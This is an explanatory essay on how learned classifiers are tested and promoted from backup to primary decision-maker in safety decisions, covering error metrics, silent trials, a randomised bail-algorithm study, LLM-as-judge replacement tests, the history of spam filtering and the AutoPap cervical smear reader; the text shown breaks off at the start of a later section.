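# When a learned classifier may replace a rule or a human in a safety decision

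## How a classifier moves from backup to first decision, and how it is tested

A classifier is a computer model that learns from examples to sort cases into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or abnormal and normal cells. More loosely, the word covers any learned system whose judgment settles a safety question, including a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, when someone asks it for a yes or no answer. Most safety decisions that now involve classifiers were originally left to a written rule or a trained person. The classifier was added as a backup or adviser, and someone later proposed that it make the first decision.

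A promotion moves a classifier from backup to first decision. The classifier is then primary, meaning that its judgment takes effect unless something else intervenes. The rule or person becomes the fallback and decides only when the classifier's judgment is missing, uncertain or being checked. A careful promotion also has a scope, which is the set of cases, places and conditions in which the classifier may decide. It also has reversal conditions, which are results or events, named in advance, that would narrow the scope or return the decision to the rule or person.

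A self-driving car's software does more than classify. Many times a second, it tracks what is around the car, predicts where everything will go next, plans a path, and controls the brakes and steering, so there is seldom a single verdict to mark right or wrong. Someone still has to decide when the software may drive with no person ready to take over, which drivers it has to match, and on what roads.

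### The roles a classifier can hold

In shadow mode, a classifier runs on real cases, but nobody acts on its recorded verdicts. As an adviser, it gives its verdict to a person, who may ignore it. As a second check, it reviews cases after the first judge has finished with them and sends some back. Next, it takes the primary role, with a human as fallback. Finally, it becomes the sole judge, with no person or rule as backup.

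Making a classifier primary changes the default outcome when it misses a dangerous case. While the classifier only advises, a person still reviews the case and may notice the danger. Once it is primary, the case goes through, quite possibly without a human ever opening it, and the miss may leave no trace unless people audit a sample of the cases the classifier passed.

The order of the checks can greatly change how many dangerous cases get through. In an example with 100 dangerous cases, a person recognises 80, a classifier recognises 90, and their mistakes are independent. If the classifier checks what the person passed, and its flag is enough to stop a case, it stops 18 of the 20 that the person missed, and 2 get through. If the classifier goes first and the person reviews only what it flags, with the power to release, the classifier misses 10 cases and the person wrongly releases 18 of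 the other 90, so 28 get through. Good results in one role are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform in another.

Testing usually starts with shadow mode, which hospitals call a silent trial. It can reveal faults that no laboratory test would show. *The silent trial* reports that the AUC of a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so a coin toss scores 0.50.) The developers found that the infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, and that the images came in a different format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of live cases. A change of this kind, in the cases or in the classifier, is called drift, and it makes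 earlier test results unreliable.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes shadow mode a separate stage because old records may lack the case mix, scanner variation and working habits of the place where the classifier will run. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital system that ran this way, with its output hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. Hiding the output ruled out automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, so the test could not measure how much of this bias would occur once clinicians saw the suggestions. *AI as an intervention* similarly says that a silent trial can record how a model behaves on live cases, but that finding out whether patients do better requires prospective trials,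 preferably randomised ones.

There is also no agreed way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that terminology and reporting vary widely and that there is no formal guidance. A statement that a classifier "ran in shadow mode" is of little use unless it also gives the number of cases, the length of the run, and who determined the right answers.

### Counting the errors

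Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the right answer, such as a biopsy, a later crash, or the judgment of an expert panel. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it doesn't flag. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

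Take 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 1%, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier catches 90 dangerous cases, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. If the prevalence were 10% instead of 1%, the same classifier would catch 900 dangerous cases, miss 100 and raise 450 false alarms, and two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A trial on a collection rich in dangerous cases can therefore overstate how many of the classifier's flags will be correct in daily use.

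Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The classifier in the table is right 94.95% of the time, while a rule that passes everything is right 99% of the time and catches nothing. The agreement rate, which is how often the classifier and the human reach the same verdict, has a similar weakness, because if a classifier and a doctor miss the same ten tumours, all ten count as agreement.

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody picks the cut-off above which a case counts as dangerous. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, which test results cannot show. At the counts in the table, the misses do more total harm than the false alarms only if one miss is more than 49.5 times as bad as one false alarm. That may well be true when a miss is an undetected cancer and a false alarm is an extra appointment.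 In spam filtering, the false alarm is the worse error, because blocking a legitimate e-mail does more harm than letting a piece of junk through.

### Better than whom, and by how much

The comparator is the rule, person or team that the classifier must match or beat, and the choice of comparator can determine the result before the trial begins. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of dangerous cases, an ideal expert 5%, a typical worker 20%, and the existing rule 30%. The classifier then beats the rule and the worker but loses to the expert. Each comparison is legitimate for some purpose, but the ideal expert is a fair standard only if such experts actually handle the cases, rather than tired generalists or nobody.

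The fourth comparator is a human who works with the classifier's help. If an organisation already uses the classifier as an adviser, promoting it would replace this assisted human. Suppose the typical worker misses 6% with the classifier's advice. Promoting a classifier that misses more than 6% on its own would then increase misses, even if it misses only half as many as an unaided worker.

A trial can aim to show superiority, which means that the new method is better, or non-inferiority, which means that it is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Non-inferiority makes sense when the classifier has some other advantage, such as speed or lower cost. Suppose the people now doing the job miss 10% of dangerous cases, the margin is 2 percentage points, and the classifier misses 10.5% in the trial. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to +1.8 points, the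 classifier passes, because the upper end is within the margin. If the trial was smaller and the interval runs from −3 to +4, the classifier fails, even though the observed difference is the same. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not establish non-inferiority, since a small enough trial will find no significant difference between almost any two methods.

The number of dangerous cases limits how precisely such a trial can measure sensitivity. The table above had 100 of them, and catching 90 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 83% to 94%. That range is too wide to support a 2-point margin on misses, even with ten thousand cases in total. If each new version need only come within 2 points of the previous one, five successive promotions can also lose 10 points without a failed trial, so new versions must still be compared with the original comparator.

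### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Often the evidence for a promotion is a clean record: so many trials and no failures. How much does that prove? Let p be the true chance of failure in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

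(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a classifier that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

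For the miss rate, n is the number of dangerous cases only. At a prevalence of 1%, a test needs about 30,000 cases to include 300 dangerous ones, and if the classifier catches all 300, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 1%. The limit also assumes that the cases are independent, and a thousand near-copies of one attack are closer to one trial than to a thousand. It applies only to the classifier and the cases in the test, so the count has to restart for a new version or a new kind of case.

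### Outcomes that the decision hides

The argument so far has assumed that someone eventually learns the right answer, but often the decision itself prevents this. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, nor does a judge who keeps a defendant in jail learn whether that person would have returned for trial. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses both examples.

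Which kind of error goes unnoticed depends on the decision. When a system blocks something, no one sees whether it would have been harmless, so false alarms are hidden. In medical screening, misses tend to be hidden, because doctors biopsy only the people who test positive.

Past records alone cannot fix this. Suppose a judge released 700 of 1,000 defendants who look identical on paper, and 70 of those released committed a new crime. An algorithm that uses only the paper record would release all 1,000. The judge saw the defendants in person and may have jailed the other 300 for good reasons that never reached the file, so we can't assume that they too would have offended at a rate of one in ten, for a total of 100 crimes. The records are consistent with any total from 70, if none of the 300 would have offended, to 370, if all of them would have.

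Researchers fill the gap with assumptions, for example that defendants with similar records are in fact similar. Recent theory still relies on such assumptions. When the human decider sees information that the algorithm lacks, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial answers, and only for particular ways of scoring errors. Its exact answers require that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what the outcome would have been.

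### A trial with judges

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids the problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The assessment is much simpler than a modern classifier, but the trial's method works for any system that can issue a recommendation in every case.

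The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly selected cases and did not see it in the other 943. The aim was to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. A miss is giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to offend. A false alarm is requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, though nobody can directly observe what that person would have done.

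Randomisation avoids this problem when researchers compare the judge with and without the score. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of these people is either released, which researchers can see, or given needless bail, which they cannot. So if the judge released 20 more harmless people per thousand with the score, the judge must also have imposed 20 fewer needless bails per thousand. Researchers can work out this difference without knowing the total number of needless bails.

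A judge made every decision, so there was no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Where the judge and the algorithm agree, the difference between them is zero. Where the algorithm recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, the outcome is on record. Where the algorithm would have released the defendant and the judge set bail, the outcome of release is unknown. This happened in 89 of the 943 cases in the group without the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how far such cases could shift the comparison in either direction, used both groups to narrow the range, and reported bounds instead of a single figure.

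Seeing the score raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70% to about 75.5%. The judge's misses, false alarms and overall accuracy did not change significantly, but anyone measuring quality by the agreement rate would have recorded an improvement.

The algorithm alone produced more false alarms, meaning needless cash bail, than the judge did. Among the cases where the judge did not see the score, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 344 and the judge imposed it in 238. The two did not generally differ significantly on misses. For new crimes, the data favour the judge if a false alarm is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio, they do not show which is better, and they do not favour the algorithm at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues puts the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new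 violent crimes. If someone considers releasing a future violent offender ten times as bad as a needless bail, the ratio is 0.1, so the trial does not show whether the judge or the algorithm is better by that standard.

The team also looked for kinds of case in which the judge ought to see the score or follow it, and found few, all with high scores and a warning for violence. Showing the score only in those cases would lower the error rate by about 0.01. Llama 3, an LLM now several generations old, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information. All these numbers warrant caution because they come from interim data, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled, in one county. They also count a decision as right or wrong only by what would have happened on release, which leaves out whether bail would have prevented anything. Other fields can still use the design. An organisation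 can randomise who sees the classifier's advice, keep a person in charge of every case, and still learn something about what the classifier would do alone.

### When people's judgment is the only standard

Some judgments can't be checked against a later outcome. Whether a message is abusive or an answer is emotionally supportive is a matter of human judgment, and people disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding when an LLM may replace the people who label such cases. The procedure tests whether the LLM represents the group of labelers better than one of its members does.

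1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too.
2. Leave one person out. For each item, work out how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the left-out person's label matches them.
3. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
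4. Test whether the model's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the money and labour that the model saves. If it does by a statistically significant amount, the model "wins" against that person.
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

The result varies greatly by task. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. On pictures of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and ragged borders. An overall pass for skin lesions would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to test each part of a proposed scope separately.

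The result also depends heavily on ε. The recommended values are 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, on the reasoning that experts cost more to replace. With ε above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly all of them failed. A cost-based allowance is defensible for research labels, but in a safety decision it gives the classifier the most leeway where it replaces the best people. The margin in a safety decision should instead be based on the harm that an extra miss would do.

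In practice the samples can be small. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, used three graduate students and 50 items for each of two tasks, with ε at 0.15. On one task, the model did at least as well as the left-out student on 89% of items, while the student did at least as well as the model on 81%. The model won against two of the three students. That is a pass, but with three students the number of wins can only be zero, one, two or three.

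*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, dropped the requirement that the same people label every item. The test draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. By default, the margin allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. It is deliberately a non-inferiority test, because a model would fail an equivalence test for making the panel more consistent. The model is compared with a typical member of the pool. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method.

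One of the datasets had independent correct answers, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. A pass means much less when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. No test of this kind can detect a mistake that the people and the model share.

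The 2025 procedure can also pass a model that misses every rare danger. Suppose that 1 item in 100 is dangerous, all the people recognise it, and a model answers "safe" every time. The model ties with everyone on 99 items and loses on one. That gap of 0.01 is far below any recommended ε, so the model passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a constant answer can pass when one label dominates, and they offer a correction that weights each item by the rarity of its label. The one dangerous item then counts for as much as the 99 harmless ones together, and the constant answer fails. But with these weights, the effective sample size for the 100 items is only about four by their formula.

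## How spam filters moved from hand-written rules to learned scores

A spam filter decides whether an e-mail reaches the inbox. Here spam is the dangerous class, a miss is spam that gets through, and a false alarm is a good message the filter blocks. People first wrote the rules for this decision by hand, and learned classifiers took over much of it from the late 1990s.

### Blocklists and keyword rules

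A blocklist names senders or servers that have sent spam before, and the mail system refuses or sets aside their mail. It doesn't stop a spammer who switches to a new address. A keyword rule looks for words such as "Viagra" or "unsubscribe". According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), keyword rules failed because the words also turn up in legitimate mail and because spammers soon began to write "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

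The rules worked at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of a collection of spam and flagged only 1.2% of good mail. Graham then spent about six months writing more rules, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more good messages.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) at Stanford and Microsoft had already raised a different objection, that a rule usually gives only a yes or no, with no measure of confidence. Blocking a legitimate message is a worse error than letting spam through, so a filter should require more certainty to block a message than to pass it, which it can't do with only a yes or no.

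### The naive Bayes filter

The filter that Sahami and colleagues built instead estimates the probability that a message is spam. It learns from mail that a person has already sorted, by counting how often each word appears in spam and in good mail. Bayes' theorem then combines the counts. Written as odds, and using only the words that are present, it gives:

P(spam | words) / P(good | words) = P(spam) / P(good) × P(w₁ | spam) / P(w₁ | good) × P(w₂ | spam) / P(w₂ | good) × …

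The first factor on the right is the odds of spam before anyone looks at the message. Each later factor is how many times more common one word is in spam than in good mail.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. The message contains three words whose frequencies the filter has learned. "Free" appears in 30% of spam and 3% of good mail, which multiplies the odds by 10. "Offer" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of good mail, which multiplies them by 20. "Tuesday" appears in 2% of spam and 10% of good mail, which multiplies them by 0.2. The odds are now 40 to 1, so the probability that the message is spam is 40/41, or about 97.6%.

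The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent within each class. "Free" and "offer" tend to appear together, so multiplying their probabilities counts some of the same evidence twice and pushes the result too close to 0 or 1. Sahami and colleagues did not believe their probabilities were very accurate, but they judged a cut-off of 99.9% reasonable after examining the values.

The new filter also used about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "be over 21", many of them taken from an existing set of rules. It added some 20 other features, including the sender's type of domain and the time of arrival. On 251 test messages, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk using words alone, and 97.1% of the messages it flagged were junk. With the extra phrases and features, the figures rose to 98.3% and 100%. The new filter "readily outperformed" the existing rules, though the paper gives no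 figures for that comparison.

The last test used all the email that one person received in a week. The filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and flagged 3 of 177 good ones. One of the three was a forwarded spam message and the other two were news stories of little interest to the recipient, so Sahami and colleagues concluded that the filter was practical for commercial use. That conclusion was generous, because 3 in 177 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of anywhere from about 0.4% to 5%, and the next three good messages flagged might have been more important.

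Graham's version, four years later, made the idea popular. Graham told the interviewer Haskins that it was only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. It gives each word a spam probability, based on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 good messages, and doubles the counts from good mail to guard against false alarms. For a new message it takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

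p = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

This is the earlier formula with even starting odds. In one borderline spam email, "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each scored 0.99, while "shortest" scored 0.047 and "sorry" 0.082. The combined score for all fifteen words was 0.9027, just above Graham's cut-off of 0.9.

Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false alarms. If he tested the filter on all of the roughly 4,000 good messages in his collection, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300, by the rule of three. The test also used only one programmer's mail, in which words like "Lisp" practically guaranteed that a message was good.

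### How sure a filter must be before it blocks

The right cut-off follows from the relative harm of the two errors. Let the harm of passing one spam message be 1 and the harm of losing one good message be λ. If a message has probability p of being spam, passing it costs p on average, and blocking it costs λ(1 − p). Blocking is the cheaper choice when

λ(1 − p) < p

which rearranges to

p > λ / (1 + λ)

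If the two errors are equally bad, λ is 1 and the filter should block messages that score above 50%. A λ of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, and a λ of 999 raises it to 99.9%. The filter therefore blocks the example message, which scores 97.6%, when λ is 9 and delivers it when λ is 999. Graham's cut-off of 0.9 fits his view, in the same essay, that for most users missing a good message is about ten times as bad as receiving spam.

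In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues used this reasoning to ask when a filter is better than nothing. They mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and compared the total harm with and without a naive Bayes filter. With λ at 999, blocking one good message counted as much as letting through 999 spam messages. At that setting, the basic version caught 74% of the spam but did more than four times as much harm as having no filter. Its error rates imply that it blocked only about two good messages, but those two outweighed all the spam it caught. One version of the filter blocked no good messages and did less harm than having no filter, though the researchers doubted that anyone could reliably find such a configuration in practice.

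With λ at 9, the basic version was about as precise as before, but it now cut the total harm to roughly a quarter of what it was without a filter. The higher value of λ assumed that blocked mail was deleted, while the lower one assumed that it was returned to the sender with a request to resend it to a private, unfiltered address. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted mail but was useful with a safety net. A spam folder is a similar safety net, because the recipient can still find a blocked message there.

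### One vote among the rules

SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers adopted, combines hand-written rules with a learned score. Each rule that matches a message adds or subtracts points. A naive Bayes component estimates the probability that the message is spam, and the program converts this probability into points and adds them to the same total. These points can outweigh a single rule but not necessarily several. If the total exceeds a threshold, 5.0 by default, the filter classifies the message as spam.

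In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam measured what each part of SpamAssassin contributed. They took all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004 and ran them in order through several versions of the filter.

| Version | Good messages blocked (of 9,038) | Spam missed (of 40,048) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 17 (0.19%) | 9.49% |
| Learned part only, with user corrections | 15 (0.17%) | 2.10% |
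| Both, with user corrections | 6 (0.07%) | 1.51% |
| Both, without user corrections | 6 (0.07%) | 7.49% |

The learned part missed less than a quarter as much spam as the rules did. It blocked about as many good messages, 15 compared with the rules' 17, but they were different messages. Nine of those blocked by the rules were personal letters, compared with one of those blocked by the learned part. The learned part also blocked eight messages in the category that includes receipts, itineraries and passwords, while the rules blocked none. These differences help explain why the combination did better than either part alone.

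The last row shows how much the result depended on people's corrections. Without them, SpamAssassin's learner trains on messages that its rules have scored. According to SpamAssassin's documentation, a message that scores below 0.1 points becomes an example of good mail by default, and one that scores above 12 becomes an example of spam. In the trial, the miss rate under this method started at about 16% and took eight months to fall below 3%.

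Over the same eight months, the miss rate of the rules alone rose from 7.7% to 11.4%. The rules had not changed, so the spam must have changed. The learned part kept receiving corrections, and its miss rate fell from 2.5% to 1.7%. These opposite trends are the study's best evidence for promoting the learned part, because a comparison on a single day would not have shown them.

SpamAssassin's design made it easy to stop relying on its learned classifier. According to its manual, each rule can have several weights, and the program picks one based on whether the classifier is on. An administrator who turns the classifier off gets rule weights suited to filtering without it.

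### Testing filters in the order the mail arrived

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) extended this kind of trial to many filters from 2005 to 2007. The first round used 318,482 messages to test 53 filters from 17 organisations. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes the round as a setting for controlled experiments rather than a search for the best entry.

*TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes a test in which each filter received one message at a time, in order of arrival, and returned a verdict and a score. The test program then gave the filter the right answer, which it could learn from before the next message came. If the mail had been split at random instead, a filter could have learned from June's spam before judging May's.

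To label X's mail correctly, Cormack and Lynam started with the labels X had produced by correcting a filter in daily use. Wherever another filter disagreed with a label, X judged the message again, and they repeated this until no labels changed. They found 421 spam messages that were originally labeled good. The best filters raised so few false alarms that these wrong labels would have made the number of false alarms appear more than ten times as high.

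The filter that ranked messages best overall came from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. It blocked 0.38% of good mail and missed 1.24% of spam. But its miss rate ranged from 0.34% to 11.74% across the four collections, so someone who chose it for its average could have received far more spam than expected. On the one public collection, SpamAssassin as installed blocked 0.06% of good mail but missed 39.5% of spam. Its learned part alone, with feedback, blocked 0.25% of good mail and missed 1.3% of spam.

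Testing a filter with immediate correction makes it look more accurate than it would be in use, because people read their mail in batches. In 2006 the organisers held back each answer until, on average, another 500 to 1,000 messages had gone by. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) reports the chance that a random spam message scores lower than a random good one. With delayed correction, that chance rose from 0.03% to 0.19% for the best filter, which is still small. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes the third round, which added users who never report errors. That round also let filters request a limited number of labels while the mail was arriving, whereas in 2006 they could request them only beforehand, from a stock of old messages. A team at Tufts University came close to full performance with a small fraction of the labels.

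These filters could not access the internet during a test, so they could not use live blocklists. The trials are good evidence that a learned score beats fixed rules at judging a message's content, but they don't show that a mail provider could do without checks on the sender.

### What Gmail kept, and what failed in January 2026

Gmail's early spam filter combined hard-wired rules, learned rules and sender reputation, according to *The War Against Spam*, an account by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen. Gmail also adopted two authentication standards early on. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes which servers may send its mail, and with DKIM, the sending system adds a cryptographic signature. Both help establish where a message came from, but not whether anybody wants it.

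Sender reputation works like a blocklist that updates itself. Gmail tracks how much spam comes from each address and domain, using its own spam classifications and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Mail from the worst sources goes straight to the spam folder.

TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* repeats the usual figure for Gmail today, that it blocks 99.9% of spam, malware and dangerous links. If that means a miss rate of 0.1%, it is about a tenth of 1.05%, the lowest miss rate that any filter achieved across all four TREC collections in 2005. But a filter that blocked all mail would score 100%, so the figure means little without a false-alarm rate and an account of how Google determines what was spam.

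The breakdown in that headline happened on 24 January 2026, when users began to see spam warnings on ordinary messages and found promotional mail unsorted. In its incident report, Google (2026) attributed the problem to overloaded spam checks, although it had looked as though the classifier was making more errors. A component that analyses incoming mail failed briefly, and other parts of the system kept retrying, which overloaded the checks for 4 hours and 53 minutes and left many messages without a full check. An automatic alarm reached engineers after ten minutes, and they added capacity, limited the retries and temporarily disabled some functions.

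The incident shows what Gmail does when it can't scan mail, though it isn't evidence about the quality of Gmail's models. Gmail delivered the affected mail up to about ten minutes late, under a banner warning that it had not scanned the message for "spam, unverified senders, or harmful software". Google said no mail was lost. This left readers to judge the messages themselves, which makes sense if losing a good message is worse than letting a bad one through. It makes less sense for phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, because missing one can do far more harm than blocking a good message.

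### Why the change was easy, and for whom

Few learned classifiers have replaced rules under such favourable conditions. Most errors did little harm, because a blocked message waited in a folder where the recipient could find it and restore it with a click, which also gave the filter a new example. People could also miss good mail without a filter. X began using one in 2002 after overlooking two important messages among bursts of spam.

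These conditions held less well as filters improved. In the trial on X's mail, the best version of SpamAssassin would have put 39,449 messages in the spam folder, 6 of them good, so a user would have had to check about 6,600 messages for each mistake found. Graham warned in 2002 that the better a filter gets, the more likely users are to ignore everything it catches. Taylor and colleagues confirm that many Gmail users hardly ever look in the spam folder. If users don't look for errors, they won't reverse them, and λ moves back towards its value for deleted mail.

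When a server refuses or discards a message before it reaches any folder, the recipient has no chance to find it. SpamAssassin's manual recommends against automatic deletion because "your users will complain", and suggests that anyone who still wants it set a score of at least 15, three times the normal threshold. But users can complain only about mail they know they should have received. The TREC figures can also miss wrongly filtered mail. One of the four collections left out whatever Gmail had already filtered from its owner's account, so any good messages among that mail could not count as errors.

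Blocking a good message also harms the sender, who has almost no say in the filtering. A recipient can click "Not Spam", but a small business or a stranger with a genuine question may never learn that the message went astray. In the trial on X's mail, a filter called CRM114 blocked 295 good messages, 15 of them from people who had never written to X before. Messages from new senders made up only about 1% of good mail, based on a small sample. The scheme of returning blocked mail at least told the sender. Androutsopoulos and colleagues noted that λ could even fall to 1 if the recipient did not care about the extra work for senders, so λ measures the recipient's losses.

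Quick labelling has its own weakness, because mail that nobody reports may still be spam. Taylor and colleagues note that fewer than half of recipients may report a new kind of spam. In that case, a system that treats unreported mail as good will add most of the new spam to its training data as good mail, and the filter will learn to let it through.

Spammers also adapt to filters, and tests on recorded mail cannot measure this. All the mail in the TREC collections was written before the filters being tested classified it, so no spammer could study a particular filter and try again. In the 2006 round, newer spam was no harder to catch than the previous year's, and Cormack concluded that spammers had not defeated filters. But spammers had not given up. Graham had hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable, yet the spam X received grew by about half in roughly two years.

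At Gmail, Taylor and colleagues saw spam campaigns change their source and content by the hour. When authentication made forged senders easier to catch, spammers opened thousands of accounts at reputable mail services and sent from them, paying people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Graham proposed giving each user a separate filter, so that spammers would have no single filter to practise on. A provider with a shared model has to keep its scores secret instead, which makes errors harder to find. Sorting the spam folder by score would help users find legitimate messages, but Taylor and colleagues warn that it would be just as useful to spammers, who regularly test whether their mail gets through.

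## How a cervical smear reader was promoted from rechecking to first screening

For a Pap smear, a clinician scrapes cells from a woman's cervix and spreads them on a glass slide. A laboratory technician called a cytotechnologist then searches the slide for cancer and changes that could lead to it. TriPath Imaging's *Form 10-K* (2001), the annual report of a company that sold screening equipment, reports that a slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells and takes five to ten minutes to read. About 92% of American smears were normal. About 5% had equivocal changes, such as ASCUS (atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance), and 2% had low-grade lesions (LSIL). High-grade lesions and cancer each made up less than 1%.

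Early lesions cause no symptoms, so a woman with a wrongly normal result has nothing to alert her to the mistake, whereas a spam filter's user can see the junk that gets through. Miss rates also varied widely between laboratories, from 5% to 55% according to TriPath Imaging, which attributes about 40% of misses to the reading of the slide and the rest to how clinicians and laboratories collected and prepared the cells. In Vivo's *Smear Campaign* reports that a 1988 federal law responded by limiting cytotechnologists to 100 slides a day and requiring experienced staff to recheck a random 10% of the slides that the first reader had called normal.

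### Choosing slides for a second look

NeoPath built a machine, AutoPap, that scored slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. The company had wanted to automate the whole job, but according to In Vivo it settled at first for quality control because the policies of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept changing. Before the FDA had approved anything, Medtech Insight reported that NeoPath planned a second version, which would score slides before the cytotechnologist examined them, and would then stop making the first.

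FDA approved the quality-control version on September 29, 1995. FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) limits it to slides a person had already read as normal. The following March, the agency that enforced the 1988 law let laboratories use AutoPap's selection in place of the random 10%.

As a rechecker, AutoPap was compared with a random draw of slides, which is easy to beat. If cytotechnologists have passed 100 abnormal slides as normal, a random tenth of the slides they passed will contain 10 of them on average. NeoPath claimed up to a fivefold improvement, which would mean finding as many as 50. When AutoPap ranked a slide too low, a person had still read it once, but using AutoPap for first screening would remove that reading.

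### The 1996 rejection

NeoPath next asked FDA to let AutoPap replace people in reading the third of smears that it rated easiest to classify as normal. *Pap results not left up to computers* (Roanoke Times, 1996) reports that FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 1 against the request in September 1996. NeoPath had studied 700 specimens and reported that people missed 173 abnormal ones while AutoPap missed 37. The advisers accepted that AutoPap was good at detecting one type of cervical cancer, but they were not satisfied that it matched people at finding dysplasia, the precancerous stage at which a complete cure is most likely.

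The 700 specimens can't have been typical of ordinary work. At the usual rate, about 56 of them would have been abnormal, less than a third of the number that people supposedly missed. NeoPath must have used a collection with an unusually high share of abnormal slides. If it chose some of them because people had misread them, the human score was bound to be poor.

The panel's chairman, the pathologist Timothy O'Leary, warned that an error of 1 or 2 percent across 60 million smears a year would add "a whole lot of additional mistakes". This somewhat overstated the risk, since AutoPap would have decided only about 20 million of those smears and people would have misread some of them anyway. But NeoPath had no trial that measured how many mistakes AutoPap would add. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that the panel called for prospective studies, which would compare AutoPap with conventional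 reading on new slides as they arrived.

### What the machine did with each slide

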